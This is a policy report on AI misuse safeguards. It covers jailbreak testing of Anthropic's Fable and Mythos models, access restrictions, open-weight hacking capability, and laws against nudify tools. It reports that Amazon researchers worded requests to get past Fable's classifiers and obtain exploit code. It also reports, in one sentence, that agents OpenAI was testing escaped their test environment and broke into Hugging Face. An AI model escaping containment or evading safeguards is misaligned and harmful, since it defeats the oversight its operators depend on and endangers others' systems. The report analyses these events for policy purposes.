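Fable made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests when the classifiers were set to block answers entirely, but nobody in those tests was trying to get around the classifiers. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable complied with none of the partner's harmful single requests. Outsiders who could earn a bounty spent more than 1,000 hours testing and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. UK AISI made some progress towards one in a short initial test. These results are impressive, but they cover only one company's most heavily guarded product, and that company chose which results to publish.

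Researchers at Amazon soon found a narrower way past the classifiers, wording requests so that Fable identified software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. That figure covers only one known technique, and blocking 99% of all jailbreaks would be much harder.

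Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can find it. The last two criteria in effect measure packaging, since a novice can use a jailbreak that is already online and works on the first try, but not one that takes skilled prompting and many retries.

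Bans come only after someone has spotted the misuse. Anthropic has banned 832 accounts for hacking, which shows that it finds offenders, but not how many of them returned under another name. Some attacks are recognisable only across many requests, so Anthropic now keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this policy causes real problems with customers.

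### The restricted release of Mythos

Before Fable, Anthropic had tried limiting who could use a model at all. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not sell it to the public. Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Mythos was a general-purpose model, but Anthropic considered it so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the industry needed time to prepare. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic gave access to a group of organisations called Project Glasswing, which includes Amazon Web Services.

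| Date in 2026 | What changed | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview announced | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Project Glasswing expanded | About 150 more, in over 15 countries, once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 released | The public got Fable; existing partners got Mythos |
| 12 June | US government restricted both | No customers |
| 26 June | Government approved a partial return of Mythos 5 | A set of American organisations |
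| 1 July | Fable 5 returned | The public worldwide |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 released | The public got Fable; vetted partners got Mythos |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos partners can use the model for hacking tasks that Fable's classifiers block. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version that removed the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the hacking ones. Varying the safeguards lets a developer match access to a customer's work instead of choosing one setting for everybody. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

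By June, the project's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in software, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The slow part was now checking, reporting and repairing the flaws, which people still had to do. Giving defenders early access to a model protects the public only if the repairs reach users before attackers have a similar model.

The suspension on 12 June exposed a weakness in these access controls. After the government learned of Amazon's jailbreak, it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. After about two weeks of work with the company, the Commerce Secretary announced that the government was relaxing its controls on the models (Fortune, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI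 developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

The suspension probably kept little from attackers. Anthropic tested eight other models, some much weaker, and every one could write the same demonstration of the flaw as Fable had written for Amazon. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, but anyone with access to the report and the other models could check it.

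The restricted release delayed public access by a length of time that depends on which models count as comparable. The public got a model of the same class after nine weeks, but with its hacking abilities blocked. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which UK AISI lists beside Mythos Preview as one of April's two big jumps in hacking ability, was publicly available by June. An open-weight equivalent took longer. In mid-October, Epoch AI placed the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models. GLM-5.3 launched in mid-August, so by that estimate it matched the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

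Novices had less need to wait for Mythos. Sperisen and colleagues point out that the models that solved RAND's hacking challenges were already on sale to the public while attention was on Mythos. Restricting Mythos withheld a serious capability, finding new flaws in important software, but many systems still contain old flaws that a public coding agent can exploit.

### Once the weights are public

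A developer that releases a model's weights permanently gives up nearly all of these controls, since people can keep and share copies. The model's tendency to refuse some requests comes with the weights, but users can train it away. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after testers asked a few more times.

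Safeguards also vary between developers. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 would help an agent develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. DNA suppliers can still refuse orders from people advised by such a model.

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It then released the weights, a step that nobody can reverse. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified the model.

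A developer's controls can keep an ability out of general use only until open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Most estimates put this lag at four to seven months.

| Source | What it measured | Open-weight models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | The best since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| UK AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
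| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

How far open models appear to lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private benchmarks may be the better guide. Such tuning could also explain why GLM-5.3 looked close to the best American models on the public benchmarks that Z.ai reported at launch but further behind on Epoch AI's index.

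A lag of six or seven months is substantial. If the length of hacking task that AI can complete doubles every 5.7 months, as Lyptus Research found, open-weight models can handle tasks a little under half as long as the best closed ones can. They can still do real damage. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox through flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working exploits for six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

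### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer that plans to publish its model's weights can try to keep the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models showed much less knowledge of the subject than unfiltered ones and performed as well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to put the knowledge back through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than safeguards added after training could withstand.

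The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the request or connected a search tool. Packaged agents usually have such a tool, which weakens the protection. The models were also far smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the rest of its training.

Filtering training data is less promising for pictures and hacking. Alibaba scored each of Z-Image's training pictures for sexual content so that it could filter them, but users can teach an image model what it lacks with a small LoRA. Medeiros and colleagues note that people share versions of open models already trained to digitally undress people. The knowledge needed for hacking overlaps with ordinary programming, so removing it would make a model worse at the work most customers want.

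### The case for open models

Defenders use open-weight models too, sometimes because a closed model's safeguards block their work. In summer 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts much of the world's open-weight AI. Safeguards on the leading American models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help with the investigation, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Z.ai has since offered to scan open-source projects for flaws.

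Researchers need a model's weights for some safety work, and UK AISI uses open-weight models in its own. Businesses can run an open-weight model on private machines without sending their data to the developer. They also avoid depending on a supplier that can raise its prices or lose permission to operate. Fable's customers lost access overnight in June, which can't happen to someone who has a copy of the weights.

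Competition from open-weight models lowers prices. UK AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents on hacking tasks that both models always solved. The lower price helps attackers as well as security teams with little money.

People who agree on these benefits disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the danger. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, who argues that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned after GLM-5.3's launch that open-weight models with top hacking skills would make threats grow much faster. Each company's view suits its business, since Hugging Face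 hosts open models and OpenAI sells access to closed ones.

The added risk of a release depends on what people can already get. One more open-weight image model adds almost nothing to the supply of sexual deepfakes, because people already have good models on their home computers and nudify apps are easier to use than any of them. The same is true of voice models. A language model that is only as good as one people can already download for free also adds little risk, unless it is much cheaper or small enough to run at home. The most important release decisions are about the first open-weight model to reach a new level of ability. The White House's voluntary reviews of AI models for hacking risk reportedly did not cover open-weight models.

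## Laws and lawsuits aimed at the makers of tools

Companies that host a nudify app or process its payments can usually choose whether to stop. A law can require them to stop, but most laws on sexual deepfakes punish only the person who made or shared an image, so the business that packaged the tool can keep serving its other customers.

### Who the laws cover

A single image can involve someone who makes it, someone who shares it, a business that supplied the tool and other companies that served that business. The main laws cover different parts of this chain.

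| Law | Sharing an image | Making one | Supplying the tool | Serving the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Crime | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Law in England and Wales | Crime | Crime | Crime since 29 June 2026 | Hosts lose their exemption once they know |
| EU ban under the AI Act | Left to other laws | Banned since 2 December 2026 | Banned since 2 December 2026, on conditions | Not covered |
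| Minnesota's 2026 law | Left to other laws | Left to other laws | Banned from 1 August 2026, on hold since 2 October | Not named |

Few of the laws American states have passed concern tools. Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 states and found that five (7.9%) explicitly target technology companies or developers. The California and New York laws cover websites where the images appear. The other three, in Tennessee, Arkansas and Texas, cover the technology that makes the images, though the Texas law exempts at least some developers of public AI software.

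Tennessee prohibits tools designed to make the forbidden material. Arkansas instead lets its attorney general sue the developer of a tool that somebody has used to make it, if the tool lacked reasonable safeguards. A nudify app that nobody has used yet could therefore break Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's. If somebody used an ordinary photo editor without such safeguards to make the material, Arkansas could sue the developer even though the editor might not break Tennessee's law.

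### The Take It Down Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent. An AI-made image counts if a reasonable person could not distinguish it from a real one. When the victim is an adult, the publisher must also intend or cause harm, and the image must not be a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish a fake is a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of 18 months if it depicts an adult and 30 months if it depicts a minor.

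Someone who uses a nudify app to make a sexual picture of an adult colleague and keeps it commits no offence under this Act, and the app's operator commits none merely by supplying the tool. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *President Trump Signs “Take It Down Act” Into Law* (2025), also reads the criminal provisions as aimed at people who post images, not at platforms. The realism test could also exclude some harmful pictures, because many nudify services often produce images that look fake.

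Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2025), this duty applies to services that serve the public and primarily provide a forum for users' content. X fits that description, but a nudify site that sends each picture only to its customer probably doesn't.

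The removal duty offers weak protection against a tool that can make another picture in seconds. A new picture of the same person is not an identical copy, so the victim has to find it and send another request.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty. By 20 May it had sent warning letters to a dozen websites, and the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims how to complain if a platform misses the deadline. The letters show that the agency is paying attention, but not how often platforms comply.

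The first sentencing under the Take It Down Act's criminal provisions came in September 2026. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that James Strahler received 15 years for crimes involving real and AI-made sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. The Act allows at most three years for one offence, so the sentence must rest on several counts or on other laws as well. Strahler used such tools, and the case did not affect the businesses that supply them.

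### Britain's offence of supplying a generator

British law first covered sexual deepfakes themselves, and three years later it covered the tools used to make them. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), a 2023 Act made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes or threaten to share them, and a 2025 Act made it a crime to create or request them. The government was slow to bring the second offence into force. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* attributes its commencement in early 2026 to the controversy over Grok.

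Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a "generator of purported intimate images". The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the thing was for generating such images, so a disclaimer on an obvious nudify site doesn't protect its operator. The maximum sentence is three years, and directors who consented to the offence or connived in it are liable along with the company.

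This offence covers packaging directly, because a "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, even if it only facilitates making the images. Someone who builds a website around another developer's model could be guilty, as could someone who shares a LoRA trained to undress people. A written guide is also electronic information, but a court would have to decide whether it counts as a generator.

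Medeiros and colleagues argue that existing laws, even those against making images, do not deter the people who distribute files and teach newcomers. Many of the forum members they studied knew about the laws and were unconcerned. But the posts they studied end in November 2025, before the new British offence existed, so the study can't show whether that offence deters anyone.

Hosting companies are exempt if they did not know that a customer had stored a generator on their servers and they remove it promptly once they know. A detailed complaint to a host can therefore have legal force that it lacked before. A host that acts slowly is not automatically guilty, since prosecutors would still have to prove the offence. A payment company is less directly involved because it handles only the money.

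The offence does not cover simply having a generator. The law is stricter for tools that make sexual images of children. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a separate offence that covers possession of these tools and carries up to five years in prison.

### The EU ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds nudify systems to the practices that the AI Act prohibits. The original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, EU governments and the European Parliament each added a version in 2026.

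The EU's ban on nudification apps officially began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Reports of the start date differ partly because the regulation came into force in late July, three days after publication, but its new prohibitions applied only later. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

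The regulation bans putting a system on the market in two situations:

1. The system's intended purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children.
2. The system was not built for that, but such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification", and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

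The first covers a nudify app. The second can cover a general chatbot or image editor, so a company cannot avoid the ban just by selling the same ability under a broader description. Using any system to make such material is also banned, even if the system itself is lawful.

The phrase about technical modification comes close to writing a skill threshold into law. A provider needs good safeguards if anybody can get a nude picture of a real person by typing one sentence, but may be outside the ban if getting one requires retraining the model. A LoRA falls between these cases, because training one takes some skill but downloading a finished file takes very little. The regulation does not settle whether adding such a file is a significant modification.

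The ban makes some allowance for open models. When people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, including as open source. This makes sense for copies that a developer can no longer change, but it gives the ban less force against a person who downloads an open model than against a company that hosts one.

The ban could apply to Grok's separate app and website, which the Digital Services Act did not cover in January. But it is limited to sexually explicit activity and exposed intimate parts, and it leaves out partially nude pictures that show neither. Many of the pictures that caused the outcry when Grok posted them on X showed women in bikinis. The ban would allow most of these, though other laws might apply.

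### Suing the operators

Prosecutors and victims can sue the operators of nudify tools even without a law specific to those tools. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 popular nudify sites in August 2024. By June 2025, 10 of the sites had gone offline or blocked visitors from California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000.

That is a real result, but a site that blocks California keeps its customers elsewhere, and Californians can often get around the block with software that disguises their location. The wider trade also survived. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 sites in early 2026, though its list may include some of the original 16.

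In June 2025 Meta filed a lawsuit in Hong Kong to stop a company based there from advertising nudify apps on Facebook and Instagram. Suing a company where it is based makes a judgment easier to enforce. But the suit concerned only advertising, so even a complete victory would leave the apps available to people who found them some other way.

Foreign operators are difficult to sue because the owners of most nudify sites hide their identities. Winning in an American court also achieves little if the operator has no staff or money in the United States.

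Britain's new offence avoids part of this problem because it applies to acts abroad by British nationals and by companies incorporated in the United Kingdom. One of the busiest nudify sites has a company registered in England, so the offence might still apply to that company wherever its servers are. Police would have to show that this company, and not its sister company in Belize, supplied the tool.

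A California law that took effect in January 2026 makes companies liable if they knowingly help a deepfake pornography service operate. If a company keeps serving such a site for more than 30 days after receiving evidence of what the site does, the law presumes that the company knew. Chiu took the same approach in his letters to Apple and Google. An American payment or hosting company has an address and assets, so a court can enforce a judgment against it even if nobody finds the site's owner.

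xAI has sued in the other direction. It has begun taking users to court for allegedly evading Grok's safeguards to make sexual images of people without their consent, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Those suits may deter some users, but they put the responsibility on the customer, which is also where most state laws put it.

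### The fight over Minnesota's ban

Minnesota passed the first state ban on nudification technology in May 2026. The law prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" a picture or doing it for them. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. The law applies to the finished service, and Ding and colleagues point out that it does not apply to the underlying model.

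xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* describes its two constitutional arguments. One is that the law restricts speech because of its content, which American courts allow only in narrow circumstances. The other is overbreadth, meaning that a law bans so much lawful speech along with the unlawful kind that a court should strike it down.

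A federal judge refused to block the law on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The judge did not assess whether xAI's arguments about speech were likely to succeed. On 2 October, an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues. Neither order settles whether a state can ban these tools.

Not all critics of the law defend xAI. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns nudify apps and Grok but calls the ban "ridiculously overbroad". The main prohibition, as Ding and colleagues quote it, contains nothing about whether the person pictured consented, so it could bar a service from altering an adult's picture even at that adult's own request.

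Minnesota replies that its law is narrowly tailored to nonconsensual sexual images, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). The state also told the appeals court that products like Grok's image generator produce a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material. That is a strong reason to have some law, but the overbreadth argument concerns what else this law prohibits.

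The EU dealt with this objection by listing exceptions. Its ban allows explicit consent, medical uses, clothes-fitting tools that don't expose intimate parts, and art that does not realistically depict an identifiable person. The EU acknowledges that the ban interferes with free expression but argues that these exceptions make the interference proportionate. The exceptions also give operators more ways to argue that the ban doesn't cover them. A nudify site may claim that its customers have consent, although the EU expects a system built for intimate images to include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent.

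### How much a general-purpose tool can be expected to prevent

A developer of a general image editor can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. Suppose its filter fails on one edit in a million and users make 100 million edits a month. If each failure counts as a violation, Minnesota's penalty would be $50 million a month (100 × $500,000), however careful the developer had been. A small company might respond by refusing all edits of people or by not serving users there.

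Britain and the EU reduce this burden by taking precautions into account. British defendants have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent nonconsensual use, and the EU requires safeguards that are reasonable and adequate for the system. The British rule is harsher in one respect, because a developer whose product counts as a generator has to prove the defence in a criminal trial. The developer of a general image editor may not need the defence if a reasonable person wouldn't think the editor was for making intimate images.

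Two tests provide good evidence that ordinary precautions work. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused requests like those Grok mostly granted in the Reuters test, and 30 face-swap apps refused every nude picture in the Cornell and Georgetown test. These results suggest that a developer has little excuse for a tool that complies with a plain request. The tests used simple requests, so they don't show that a filter can stop a determined user.

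A ban could also hinder lawful research, because someone testing whether safeguards work may need to build or adapt a generator. British law protects people who do this to prevent or investigate crime, or to assist Ofcom, but an academic studying the technology for other reasons might have to rely on the general defence. The EU text expressly protects legitimate testing for child abuse material where national law allows it.

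### Whether the laws reduce use

No one yet knows whether any of these laws has reduced use of the tools. The study of forum posts around the House vote on the Take It Down Act comes closest to answering this, but it measured sharing rather than use of the tools, and it could not separate the law's effect from that of the MrDeepFakes closure.

The bans on tools are too recent to have produced much data, but researchers could use their dates as natural experiments. Minnesota's law was in force for about nine weeks before the appeals court suspended it. If nudify sites blocked Minnesota in August and returned in October, their traffic from the state should have fallen and then recovered, while traffic from similar states followed its earlier trend. A fall without a recovery would be harder to interpret, since some operators might be waiting for the final ruling before they return.

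In early 2026, people in Britain could open 163 of the 181 sites on the Institute's list, which gives researchers a baseline. They could try the same addresses again, search for replacement sites, and compare the change with that in a country that has no such law. They would also need traffic estimates, because closing 100 little-used sites could matter less than closing the largest one.
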